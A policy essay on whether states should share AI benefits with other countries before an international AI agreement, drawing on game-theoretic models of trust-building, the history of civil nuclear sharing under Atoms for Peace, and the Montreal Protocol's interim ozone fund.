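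Low-risk sharing, such as funding a training course, doesn't require the donor to trust anyone, so it is easy to start even between suspicious governments. But a company looking for customers might fund the same course, so the course alone is little evidence of the donor's motives. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* points out that distrustful officials may also dismiss a sincere offer. It recommends a series of agreements that let each side test the other's good faith at limited risk.

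The economist Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who decide together how much to put at stake over time, each not knowing whether the other is the kind that cooperates or betrays. In the most efficient outcomes, they generally start small and let the stakes grow, and the two kinds of partner soon reveal themselves. Two cooperative partners can succeed no matter how pessimistic they were at first. The quick sorting depends on the partners committing to a plan, and it is absent from the outcome Watson finds under a strict condition about renegotiating the plan along the way.

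### When the small step fails

A simple example shows both the attraction of starting small and the danger. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a partner is trustworthy. Full-scale cooperation gains it 10 with a trustworthy partner and loses it 10 with an untrustworthy one. Starting at full scale is worth

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2,

so the government should refuse. Now suppose it begins at one tenth of the scale, where it can gain or lose only 1, and moves to full scale only if the partner honours the first step. If untrustworthy partners cheat at once, the plan is worth

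0.4 × (1 + 10) − 0.6 × 1 = +3.8.

The small step has made cooperation worthwhile because it exposes untrustworthy partners while they can do little damage. But a clever one may behave well now to get the larger prize later. If all untrustworthy partners do that, the plan is worth

0.4 × (1 + 10) + 0.6 × (1 − 10) = −1.

In that case the government has learned nothing from the first step. The chance that its partner is trustworthy is still 0.4 and going to full scale is still worth −2, so it would do better to stop and keep its gain of 1. With these numbers, expansion is worthwhile only if more than a third of untrustworthy partners reveal themselves by cheating in the first step. They have little reason to cheat that early. If the reward for cheating grows with the scale, a partner would cheat at once only if it thought the chance of ever reaching full scale was less than one in ten.

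*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) reports an experiment in which people responded to this temptation. The 110 participants each played 20 two-round games, with a new partner for each game. In each round, players could either take some points for themselves or cooperate by giving their partner three times as many. The total at stake was fixed, but its division between the rounds varied. When nine tenths of the total was at stake in the second round, players cooperated in 78% of their first-round choices and only 8% of their second-round choices. Across all games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in the first round of 232 games, and both cooperated again in only 26 of those.

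Starting small still helped, if the first step wasn't too small. Pairs earned the most, 32.7 points on average, when the second round held 60% of the stakes. They earned about 25 when a single round held all the stakes, and 26 when the second round held 90%. Andreoni and Samuelson concluded that the second round should have one and a half to two times the stakes of the first. Negotiators shouldn't copy that ratio directly into a treaty, because the players knew that the second round was the last, whereas a government that cheats on a long programme usually has future benefits to lose.

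The experiment does point to a problem, though, because good behaviour when the stakes are tiny is weak evidence of good behaviour when they are large. A low-risk programme is tiny compared with what a comprehensive agreement would cover. A health ministry that looks after its clinic software hasn't shown what it would do with enough chips to train a frontier model. The nuclear policy researcher Sarah Bidgood, who thinks GRIT could still help the United States and Russia, notes another scholar's similar criticism that nothing in the method itself ensures that partners stay trustworthy as the stakes and the temptation rise.

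Adding larger intermediate steps would help. In the example above, a first step at half scale would be worth +3 whether untrustworthy partners cheated immediately or waited. But it would put 5 at risk instead of 1, and with AI a step that large might no longer be low-risk. The safer course is to justify the first programme by its direct benefits and practical lessons, treat any trust it builds as a bonus, and recheck each partner before every increase.

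### What markets would deliver anyway

Early sharing can waste money if companies would soon have sold the same thing at a price people could afford. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in early 2025, sending a million tokens a month to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, and getting a million back cost about $18. That was roughly 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, so a subsidy would have made a difference. At a tenth of the price, the same use would cost less than 1% of monthly output per person in India and less than 2% in Ethiopia, and a fund that had committed to five years of subsidies would be paying for something many users could buy themselves.

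Falling prices don't help people without an internet connection, and they do little for people living on less than the equivalent of $3 a day, who are one in ten people according to figures Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. They also won't produce speech data for a language with few paying customers. A programme can avoid most of the waste by focusing on gaps like these and committing to subscriptions and cloud credits for only a year or so at a time.

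The market objection is a poor argument for waiting, because if a subsidy is redundant now, it will be just as redundant after a treaty. Markets also erode the value of benefits that a giver holds back. A state may care a great deal today about access to a certain model, but not at all in two years, when it can download an equivalent. By then, a giver that withheld access will have helped nobody and can no longer use that access to bargain.

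### The leverage objection

A state has no reason to sign an agreement to get benefits it already has. Suppose that a state would lose 8 by joining, because it must accept inspections and limits on its own AI projects, and would gain 3 in greater safety and 7 in shared benefits. The gain of 10 exceeds the loss, so it joins. Now suppose that the giver hands over 4 of the 7 unconditionally before the talks. The state keeps those 4 whatever it decides, so joining brings only 3 in safety and the remaining 3 in benefits. That total of 6 is less than the loss of 8, so it stays out.

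The terms of the early benefit can change this result:

| What the giver does | What the state gains by joining | Cost of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves all 7 for members | 3 + 7 = 10 | 8 | Joins |
| Gives 4 of the 7 unconditionally | 3 + 3 = 6 | 8 | Stays out |
| Gives 4 of the 7 now, but will withdraw them from non-members | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 8 | Joins |
| Gives an additional 4 and still reserves all 7 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 8 | Joins |

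Revocable benefits preserve leverage only if the recipient believes the giver would withdraw them. If a state sees an even chance that the giver will cut off non-members, the benefit worth 4 adds only 2 to the value of joining, and the state is indifferent between joining and staying out. The threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would close clinics, and a planner who would never switch off a hospital's diagnostic tool should not count it as leverage. Revocable benefits also create the dependence that worries advocates of self-determination.

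Additional benefits avoid this problem, but the giver eventually provides more (11 instead of 7 in the last row). It may be able to do this if the early benefits come from an aid budget and the reserved ones are things aid agencies don't have, such as large amounts of compute or access to unreleased models. Even without adding benefits, the giver can release a little less than 2 of the original 7 early and the state will still join.

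The example also assumes that the state believes the giver's promises. Suppose the state thinks there is only a 70% chance that the reserved 7 will arrive. It then values them at 4.9, so joining is worth 7.9 and the state stays out. If the giver delivers 1 of the 7 early and this raises the state's confidence to 90%, the other 6 are worth 5.4 and joining is worth 8.4, so the early gift leads the state to join. The percentages are invented, but the effect is plausible wherever doubt about delivery is a bigger obstacle than the size of the offer.

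How much risk to accept depends on how much the agreement matters. Suppose a programme is worth 5 and an agreement that prevents a catastrophe is worth 1,000. The programme then does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of agreement by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so people who expect a great deal from an agreement will want clear reasons to think that a project won't make one less likely. People who doubt that any agreement is coming will give more weight to the programme's own benefits.

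Using benefits as leverage also has drawbacks. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier AI state could restrict technology that markets would otherwise have spread, then offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for concessions. Reserving benefits for states that give up an AI programme could also encourage others to start one so that they have something to trade. Withholding a benefit gives a state leverage only if nobody else will supply it. If the United States withholds training places while China offers thousands, the country seeking them loses little and has one more reason to side with China.

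Early sharing may also make negotiation seem less urgent. Recipients may be content with what they have, and frontier AI states can point to their generosity when asked about limits on training. Something similar may have happened with the 1963 test ban treaty. Clinton St. Quarterly printed the complaint that the treaty succeeded only because it left out underground testing, and that it then legitimised such testing.

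The main obstacles to a comprehensive agreement are disagreement over thresholds, weak methods of verification, and rivalry between the United States and China. Withholding cloud credits from universities or a crop-disease tool from Malawi would solve none of them. Sharing is more likely to delay an agreement when a programme becomes large enough for governments to present it as a substitute. The donor can then make further expansion depend on progress in the talks while continuing to fund services that people already use.

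### Which states have something to give up

Most low- and middle-income countries have no frontier AI programme to give up. An agreement might ask them to report large data centres, stop chip smuggling, and refuse to host developers trying to escape the rules. These duties take staff and money, but they cost far less than closing a national programme. If joining costs such a state 2 instead of 8, it still joins after receiving the 4 unconditionally, because it gains another 6, so the leverage given up by sharing early was not needed. Many of these countries have also had no part in making the rules. A UN report cited by Dennis and colleagues found that 118 countries were in none of the major recent AI governance initiatives it examined outside the UN. Making people in those countries wait for an agreement would penalise them for a delay that their governments can do little to shorten.

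Some middle-income countries are exceptions. A state that hosts very large data centres, or that many smuggled chips pass through, has something frontier AI states badly want. It makes sense to tie any offer of advanced chips to controls on where they go. Rural broadband and teacher training can go ahead there without conditions, since they are unlikely to determine whether the country cooperates on chips.

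A rival frontier state would have to give up money, prestige and perhaps military advantage to join an agreement, and a package of narrow health tools would not come close to compensating it. The benefits that might persuade it, such as access to top models, chips or security guarantees, are rarely low-risk. Giving them early could also backfire. Dennis and colleagues point to models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, so that a follower that would have stayed out of a race decides it can win. A believable promise to share the gains later could instead discourage racing, because losing would do less harm to the loser.

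There is a case for waiting for an agreement before sharing anything that would strengthen a rival, but small exchanges can begin earlier. *When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026) models competitors who exchange knowledge and finds that an exchange starts only if the advantage given up is small enough. Reports of accidents, or methods for stopping a model from leaking dangerous information, might meet that condition. Exchanging them would also let each government see whether the other answers honestly.

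### A rule for deciding

A giver should start a low-risk project now if it would be worth the money even without a later agreement, if the recipients could not soon get the same thing elsewhere, and if withholding it would be unlikely to change whether any state joins an agreement. Rural connectivity, local-language data and narrow public-service tools will usually meet these conditions in countries without frontier programmes. The giver also needs enough money to keep its promise for the full term, because breaking the promise may do more harm than never making it.

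If withholding a benefit might affect whether a state joins the agreement, the giver should consider whether it could realistically withdraw the benefit later without seriously harming the people using it. If it could, as with extra cloud credits for researchers, interim sharing is reasonable, with an end date and published terms for members and non-members. If it couldn't, the giver should hold the benefit back or find additional money so that the offer to members stays intact. Anything that would help a rival catch up at the frontier should wait for an agreement with working verification.

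The strongest reason to reverse a decision to start early would be a serious negotiation, close to completion, in which an undecided state has asked for the same benefit in return for joining. A short delay would then do little harm and could gain a great deal. A recipient might also begin its own frontier programme or become a major route for diverted chips, which would make its cooperation both more valuable and harder to secure. If prices fell sharply, that would be a reason to end a subsidy and spend the money on something that users still can't buy.

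A decision to wait can also become wrong later. If talks stall for a year or two, or another supplier offers the same benefit, the giver no longer gains anything by withholding it, and people who could have used it still go without.

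## Sharing first and writing rules later: civil nuclear technology

Civil nuclear technology is the best-known case of governments sharing a dual-use technology first and agreeing on most of the rules later. From the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union supplied reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. Stricter export conditions and stronger inspections followed over the next four decades, and the suppliers are still recovering some of the early fuel.

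### How the rules followed the reactors

Governments originally planned to write the rules before sharing the technology. In 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada supported the peaceful spread of nuclear technology but said they would withhold certain knowledge until there were *safeguards*, meaning checks that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the explanation that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Meanwhile, Congress passed a law to keep the technology in American hands.

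By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs, and President Eisenhower changed course. In his Atoms for Peace speech he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union donate nuclear material to a stockpile run by a new international agency, from which other countries could draw for research and power. The speech did not mention safeguards, according to *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022), a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency. Eisenhower expected a different security benefit, which was that the Soviets couldn't put the uranium they donated into weapons. The United States dropped the stockpile during later negotiations, so the sharing went ahead without the arms control that Eisenhower had attached to it.

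In 1954 Congress allowed the government to make nuclear agreements with individual countries. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel, grants and training to states that agreed not to develop nuclear weapons. The two governments decided the checks in each agreement, and the early agreements included clauses on returning American uranium. Other suppliers did the same. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) assembled data on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000.

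The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that states did not use it for weapons. Promotion was much easier. The agency hired its first inspector two years after opening and carried out its first inspection in 1962, nine years after Eisenhower's speech. Developing countries suspected that the great powers wanted to use inspections to limit their access to the technology, and early safeguards covered only selected facilities in a few states. In 1964 and 1965, American and Soviet negotiators helped extend the safeguards guidelines to all types of reactor.

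The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made safeguards a general obligation. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection, and the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A committee then spent months deciding what inspectors could do. Countries that sold uranium ore successfully lobbied to exempt such raw materials from the checks. The final guidelines called for states to provide only the minimum information inspectors needed, and did not define "verification".

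In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. The main check on the reactor was India's promise of peaceful use, and India called the explosion peaceful. The following year the main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate export controls. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, even those it had not supplied. The suppliers group adopted the same condition only in 1992, as Miller notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). By then inspectors had learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. This discovery helped produce a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider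 access, but the agreement is voluntary and several states have refused it.

### Highly enriched uranium

The most serious mistake of the early years concerned reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20% and cannot be used in a weapon. Uranium at 20% or more is highly enriched, and bombs typically use uranium enriched to around 90%. Pomper, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues explain in *The Final Stretch* (2021) that the simplest nuclear weapon fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and that experts think a rich and well-organised terrorist group could build one. The metal is weakly radioactive, so a thief could handle it fairly safely and border guards would struggle to detect it.

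Atoms for Peace began with low-enriched fuel only. In the 1960s, scientists wanted more powerful research reactors. Engineers could have developed a denser low-enriched fuel, but it was easier to raise the enrichment of existing fuels to 90% or more. Once this fuel was readily available, most research reactors used it, including many that would have run well without it. A report for a US government energy agency said that "some time in the 1960s our attention wandered", and some operators later said they had never considered using anything else.

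US exports peaked at more than 2,500 kg in 1967 and still averaged about 1,200 kg a year by the early 1970s. The IAEA assumes that a state needs 25 kg of uranium-235 for a first weapon. At the average enrichment of all US exports, about 73%, a typical year's shipments contained

1,200 × 0.73 ÷ 25 ≈ 35

times that amount. Most of it went to Canada, Japan and western Europe, but Iran, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also received some. In 1964 the government reportedly began selling the fuel without requiring customers to send it back after use.

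India's test changed the US government's view of these exports, even though India had used plutonium rather than uranium. In 1977 the Carter administration announced that any shipment above 15 kg would need the president's approval, and in 1978 the Energy Department began a programme to convert reactors to low-enriched fuel. Because the physics had not changed since the 1950s, a review in the early 1960s, when operators first asked for higher enrichment, could have reached the same conclusion before most of the uranium left the country.

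Operators would not give up their highly enriched fuel without a replacement, so recovering it required scientists to develop denser low-enriched fuels and test them in reactors. One promising design failed those tests in 2004. The most powerful reactors are the hardest to convert. Pomper and colleagues expected in 2021 that this work would need steady funding for nearly two more decades.

Operators also had to agree to convert their reactors. Conversion could cost money and reduce a reactor's performance, so they wanted to know that competing laboratories would convert too and that the United States would take the old fuel. The United States government undermined both assurances. Its take-back policy for highly enriched fuel lapsed in 1988, and it did not replace the policy until 1996. Into the 1990s, the Energy Department was planning a large new reactor that would use highly enriched fuel.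 In 2005, Congress made it easier to export highly enriched uranium to medical isotope producers in Canada and Europe, while American officials were pressing other countries to give it up.

Funding and political attention for the programme were inconsistent. In the 1980s two US agencies argued over which should pay for conversion, and the programme nearly closed. It had started with cooperative operators in places such as Japan and western Europe, which made technical sense but gave Congress little reason to think it was preventing proliferation. The US government brought its scattered recovery programmes into one office and promised about $450 million over ten years only after the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

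Even small shipments are complicated. World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela* describes the removal in 2026 of 13 kg of uranium from a reactor that had stopped running in 1991. An American team packed the uranium into a cask, Venezuelan soldiers guarded it for more than 100 miles to the coast, and a British company shipped it to South Carolina, with the IAEA applying safeguards throughout. The job was fast, and the uranium left the reactor less than six weeks after the first site visit. The United States had to press Ukraine for nearly two decades before all of its highly enriched uranium was removed. In 2007 the United States paid $35 million to move used fuel containing 80 kg of highly enriched uranium from the Czech Republic to Russia, or roughly $440,000 per kilogram.

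According to IAEA totals reported by World Nuclear News, 111 research reactors and isotope facilities had converted from highly enriched uranium or shut down by 2026, and suppliers and their partners had returned or otherwise disposed of more than 6,930 kg of the material. Pomper and colleagues count 33 countries, plus Taiwan, that no longer have any. This is real progress, but the work is unfinished. In 2021, more than 80 reactors still used the fuel, over half of them in Russia. US officials put the amount removed by then at 6,811 kg. If the two totals cover the same material, suppliers and their partners dealt with only about 120 kg more over the next five years.

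### Did civil assistance spread the bomb?

Leftover uranium is dangerous even if nobody ever uses it. Political scientists disagree about whether civil nuclear assistance led more countries to seek weapons.

Fuhrmann used the data on bilateral agreements in statistical tests and case studies. Countries that received civil assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. According to the journal's summary, Fuhrmann finds that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

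Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, looked instead at the IAEA's own aid projects since 1972. They expected some of this aid to make a weapons programme cheaper, and so more tempting. They found that help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the making and processing of reactor fuel, was linked to a substantially higher chance that a state would seek weapons. This is plausible because the equipment that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb.

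Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. In the comparisons below, a country has an energy programme if it has a power reactor running or under construction. The second row counts only running reactors.

| Miller's comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
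| The same, counting only running reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first two rows point in opposite directions, and neither difference is statistically significant. Countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes weapons easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine regressions, using three measures of energy programmes and three sets of controls. In seven, energy programmes were associated with lower odds of seeking weapons, but none of the nine results was clearly different from zero. With the broadest measure and controls for wealth and industry, an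 energy programme raised the estimated odds by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

Miller's explanation, in the bottom half of the table, is that a power programme gives a country skills and equipment but also attracts foreign intelligence agencies and makes the country dependent on imported fuel. When the United States pressed Taiwan over its nuclear work in 1977, most Taiwanese officials at one meeting wanted to accept the American demands because they expected nuclear power to supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The intelligence figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they come only from declassified documents and because the assessments of countries with energy programmes contained more false alarms and were not significantly more accurate overall.

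Much of the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller comes from what they measured. Fuhrmann's count includes agreements on research reactors and training, and more than 20 of the countries that signed nuclear power agreements never started building a power station. General skills and research equipment may help a weapons programme, while a power station may instead tie a country to foreign suppliers and inspectors.

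*Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans, 2011) argues that assistance can even slow weapons work by giving scientists contacts and job offers abroad. Yugoslavia received three research reactors and technology for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and it worked on weapons for at least 15 years. But many of its best scientists left. In 1968 French visitors found that a fifth of the scientific staff at its main nuclear institute were working abroad. Ivan Supek, who ran another institute, stayed and used his international reputation to oppose the regime's nuclear plans. President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, and within a month the acting director of Supek's old institute left for a research post in Washington.

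This collapse had causes besides foreign contacts. The programme was badly run, the government halved its budget in 1966, and Yugoslavia had just opened its borders. Hymans accepts that very large countries such as India could lose scientists and still build a bomb. He also cites statistical work by Philipp Bleek. Some of Bleek's models linked civil aid to a lower chance of acquiring weapons, but Bleek suspected that this result came from a missing variable.

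### Why cause is hard to establish

Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that suppliers favoured allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country may receive reactors because it has a dangerous neighbour, and want a bomb for the same reason. Governments already interested in weapons also have more reason to ask for nuclear help.

A made-up example shows how misleading it can be to compare countries that received civil nuclear aid with countries that did not. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries have leaders who privately want a bomb, and that half of those 20 start a weapons programme whether or not anyone helps them, while none of the other 80 do. Interested governments ask for civil aid more often, so 16 of the 20 receive it, compared with 24 of the 80. Weapons programmes start in 8 of the 40 countries with aid (20%) and 2 of the 60 without it (about 3%).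 Aid appears to make a weapons programme six times as likely, although it has no effect in this example.

Researchers can adjust for rivalries, wealth and alliances, but not for what a leader privately wants. Selection can also make aid look safer than it is, if suppliers refuse the most worrying customers or mostly help countries that an ally already protects. The order of events also complicates the evidence, because in Miller's data five countries, including France and South Korea, started building power reactors only after they had begun to seek weapons.

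The studies also rest on very few cases. Miller's percentages imply about 15 new weapons programmes in roughly 6,200 country-years (one country observed for one year). Only four of those programmes began in a country with a power reactor running or under construction. When Miller left out Iran, whose reactor project had stalled when its weapons work began, the only nearly significant result disappeared. The studies give good reason to worry about fuel-cycle help, but little reason to think that every kind of civil assistance carries the same risk. A planner can't use them to work out how many weapons programmes Atoms for Peace caused.

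### Did sharing make inspection possible?

The best defence of Atoms for Peace is that countries accepted inspectors because they were getting something in return. Davenport, drawing on Roehrlich's archival research, describes access to nuclear technology as a necessary trade-off for control over its use. Developing countries disliked inspections from the start, and they still press the IAEA to put more emphasis on technical help. An agency that offered only inspections would probably have had far fewer members. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed an inspectorate in 1970, the IAEA already had one, with staff and some experience.

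This explains the wide membership better than it explains the improvement in inspections. Roehrlich's history gives much of the credit for stronger safeguards to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, particularly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Later improvements followed shocks such as India's test and the discoveries in Iraq. The need to keep reluctant members limited how strict the rules could be. The failure of the 1946 plan also doesn't prove that sharing had to come first, because superpower rivalry might have defeated any plan that year.

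Sharing let suppliers add conditions later, as long as customers needed regular deliveries. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the 1940s partly to prepare for building a bomb. By 1963 its officials had decided that reactors using enriched uranium made more financial sense, but the fuel had to come from the United States, subject to American inspections. The United States kept the price low partly to encourage that choice. Dependence on American fuel was one reason Sweden decided against building a bomb.

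Research reactors and training could have attracted members to the IAEA even if the United States had exported only low-enriched uranium, which would have been enough for many of the reactors it supplied. The history therefore supports sharing a safer version of a technology early much more than it supports exporting bomb-grade fuel, as the United States did.

### What carries over to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because the differences show which policies won't work. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Proposals such as Chips for Peace or an "IAEA for AI" often start with chips because they are physical objects that few companies make and officials can count. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

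The experience with uranium suggests that the giver and recipient should agree on how chips will be returned before any are sent. The agreement should specify who pays for transport, what the recipient will use instead, and what happens if the giver's budget runs out. The giver also has to follow its own rules. A government will have trouble persuading a university abroad to give up powerful hardware if it exempts its own laboratories, as the Energy Department did with its planned reactor.

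Enrichment levels also rose because higher grades were convenient, and no one asked whether each reactor needed them. The same could happen with model capability in AI programmes if a provider upgrades every user to its newest model. A clinic that does well with an older or narrower system should have to show why it needs a stronger one.

As with reactor fuel, a provider of cloud time or access to a hosted AI model can attach new conditions at the next renewal. This works only if recipients can't easily go elsewhere. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel for the most common type of reactor, and nearly all of those 12 were in the suppliers group. In AI, by contrast, a recipient who dislikes the terms of a hosted model can often download an open one.

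According to Hymans, foreign contacts may make scientists less willing to work on secret military projects, but in Yugoslavia the brain drain that hindered such work also ruined civilian research. An AI training programme that relies on brain drain for its safety would therefore fail to share the benefits of AI.

Published model weights have no nuclear counterpart. Once the cask left Venezuela, the country no longer had the uranium. A university that "returns" a model can keep a perfect copy, as can anyone it shared the file with, and no inspector can show that every copy is gone. Miller's argument about detection is also weaker for AI, because a power reactor is large and needs foreign suppliers, while a downloaded model can run on ordinary-looking servers. The 20% enrichment threshold for uranium has also stayed the same since the 1950s, whereas limits on compute soon become outdated.

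Nuclear suppliers could add rules late because much of what they had exported was still in known buildings. The United States did not require safeguards on all of a customer's facilities until 25 years after Eisenhower's speech, and even then there was still exported uranium to recover. An AI programme can add rules to a hosted service after launch, but it has to settle the rules for releasing weights before the first download.

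## Starting on an interim basis during negotiations: ozone and climate

Governments trying to protect the ozone layer were more cautious than nuclear suppliers, who shared first and then spent decades adding rules. They began paying for projects under temporary rules, with an end date, while they waited for the permanent rules to take legal force. The fund they opened this way in 1991 still operates. Governments also started early on climate policy, with carbon credits, a three-year aid pledge and payments for protecting forests, but the results were more mixed.

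### How the ozone fund opened early

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on these chemicals and took effect in 1989. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year could delay their cuts for ten years. The treaty also mentioned financial and technical help. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that many developing countries thought this was little more than a promise.

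China and India refused to join. They still used only a small share of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, but by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Growth in countries like these could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. China and India argued that rich countries should pay, since those countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of the CFCs.

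In 1989 Chinese delegates proposed an international fund. The United States resisted until days before the parties met in London in June 1990 (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Nobody knew what the whole phase-out would cost. During the talks, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated a paper arguing that this was no reason to wait, because payments could increase gradually as governments learned more.

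The parties then adopted a treaty amendment to create a permanent fund, but the amendment needed 20 ratifications to take effect. At the same time, they took an ordinary meeting decision, UNEP's *Decision II/8*, to open an interim fund on 1 January 1991 for three years or until the permanent one replaced it. This decision needed no ratification, so the interim fund could open while national governments were still considering the amendment.

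The fund's lifespan was provisional, as was the committee that ran it, and the parties had to review the committee's terms within three years. The basis for payment was firmer, since the fund would meet all "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Donors also promised this money on top of their other aid.

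The committee had seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If its members could not agree, a proposal needed two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. With all 14 voting, that meant at least ten votes, including four from each group, so the seven donors and three recipients could not pass a proposal together. Rich countries paid according to the scale used for the UN budget, with a ceiling of 25% for any one country. The United States owed $13.3 million a year.

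The committee first met in September 1990, before the fund opened. By June 1991 it had approved $7.9 million of work by three international agencies, although only two countries had ratified the amendment (UNEP, *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1991). The amendment took effect in August 1992, seven months late. By that November the committee had approved 60 projects to eliminate more than 30,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals (UNEP, *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*, 1992). That was a fifth of what the developing countries in the treaty consumed. If the parties had waited for the permanent fund, which opened in January 1993, most of this work would probably have begun about two years later.

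But ozone negotiators in 1990 were much further along than AI negotiators are today. They already had a treaty with binding limits and had agreed on the text of the permanent fund. The ozone case is therefore good evidence for using temporary rules to avoid waiting for ratification, but weaker evidence for sharing benefits before anyone has agreed on what the limits should be.

### A budget that grew as countries joined

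Under UNEP's *Annex IV*, the interim fund started at $160 million over three years, and the parties could add up to $80 million as more countries joined. In London, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher similarly promised at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

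China had estimated that complying would cost it about $40 million in the first three years. It joined on 14 June 1991, and a week later the parties raised the fund's budget by that amount. India had joined by November 1992, when its environment minister presided over the parties' meeting in Copenhagen. There the parties set the 1993 contributions in UNEP's *Decision IV/18*, which brought the three-year total to the ceiling agreed in London.

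| When the parties set the budget | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | $53.3m | $53.3m | $53.3m | $160m |
| June 1991, after China joined | $53.3m | $73.3m | $73.3m | $200m |
| November 1992, after India joined | $53.3m | $73.3m | $113.3m | $240m |

The last increase was presumably for India, though other countries had joined by then too.

This arrangement avoided the leverage problem that early sharing can create. Only members could draw on the fund, so China and India gave up money by staying out. Existing recipients had less reason to worry about two very large countries joining, because the budget would grow when they did. Donors did not have to pay the extra $80 million unless more countries joined.

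Some countries received help preparing before they joined the treaty. About a year before China joined, a UN expert group helped it study how to phase out the chemicals and draw up a three-year plan. The World Bank did similar work in other countries outside the treaty, and its representative said this let the bank respond quickly when they joined.

### The clause that tied compliance to finance

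The London amendment gave developing countries some protection if donors failed to pay. In its current form, UNEP's *Article 5* states that these countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the promised finance and technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because the help was inadequate can notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance procedures against the country before then.

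The clause does not automatically release a country from its obligations, since the parties still decide what to do. But it makes the arrangement conditional for both sides, because recipients had to reduce their use of the chemicals, and donors who did not pay would find it harder to enforce that requirement.

### Why China and India joined

The timing suggests that the fund mattered a great deal to China and India. At the meeting that created it, delegates from both countries said they would recommend joining the treaty. Zhao and Ortolano, who interviewed officials in Beijing, report in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that China's ministries had agreed among themselves not to sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

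Both countries also had a trade reason to join, because the treaty banned trade in the controlled chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. China's light industry ministry wanted to join because refrigerators made with CFCs would otherwise lose export markets. The chemical industry ministry was more worried that imported substitutes would close new Chinese factories. Zhao and Ortolano also found that Chinese scientists had pressed for action, that leaders wanted the country to look responsible, and that the environment agency saw a chance to gain authority.

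India was more reluctant. About two thirds of its users of these chemicals were small or informal businesses, and the government did not know how to find them all, let alone convert them. Officials also feared that India would depend on substitutes it could not make, so money without technology might not have been enough. *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that the environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, agreed to recommend the treaty only after days of argument over access to new technology.

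Pfluger concludes that China and India joined mainly because of financial and technical help, with the threat of trade sanctions in support. That seems about right, since the trade restrictions had been in the treaty since 1987 and had not persuaded either country by themselves. But they made staying out more expensive, so a fairly modest fund could change the decision. Nobody can know what the two countries would have done if donors had offered the fund without the trade restrictions.

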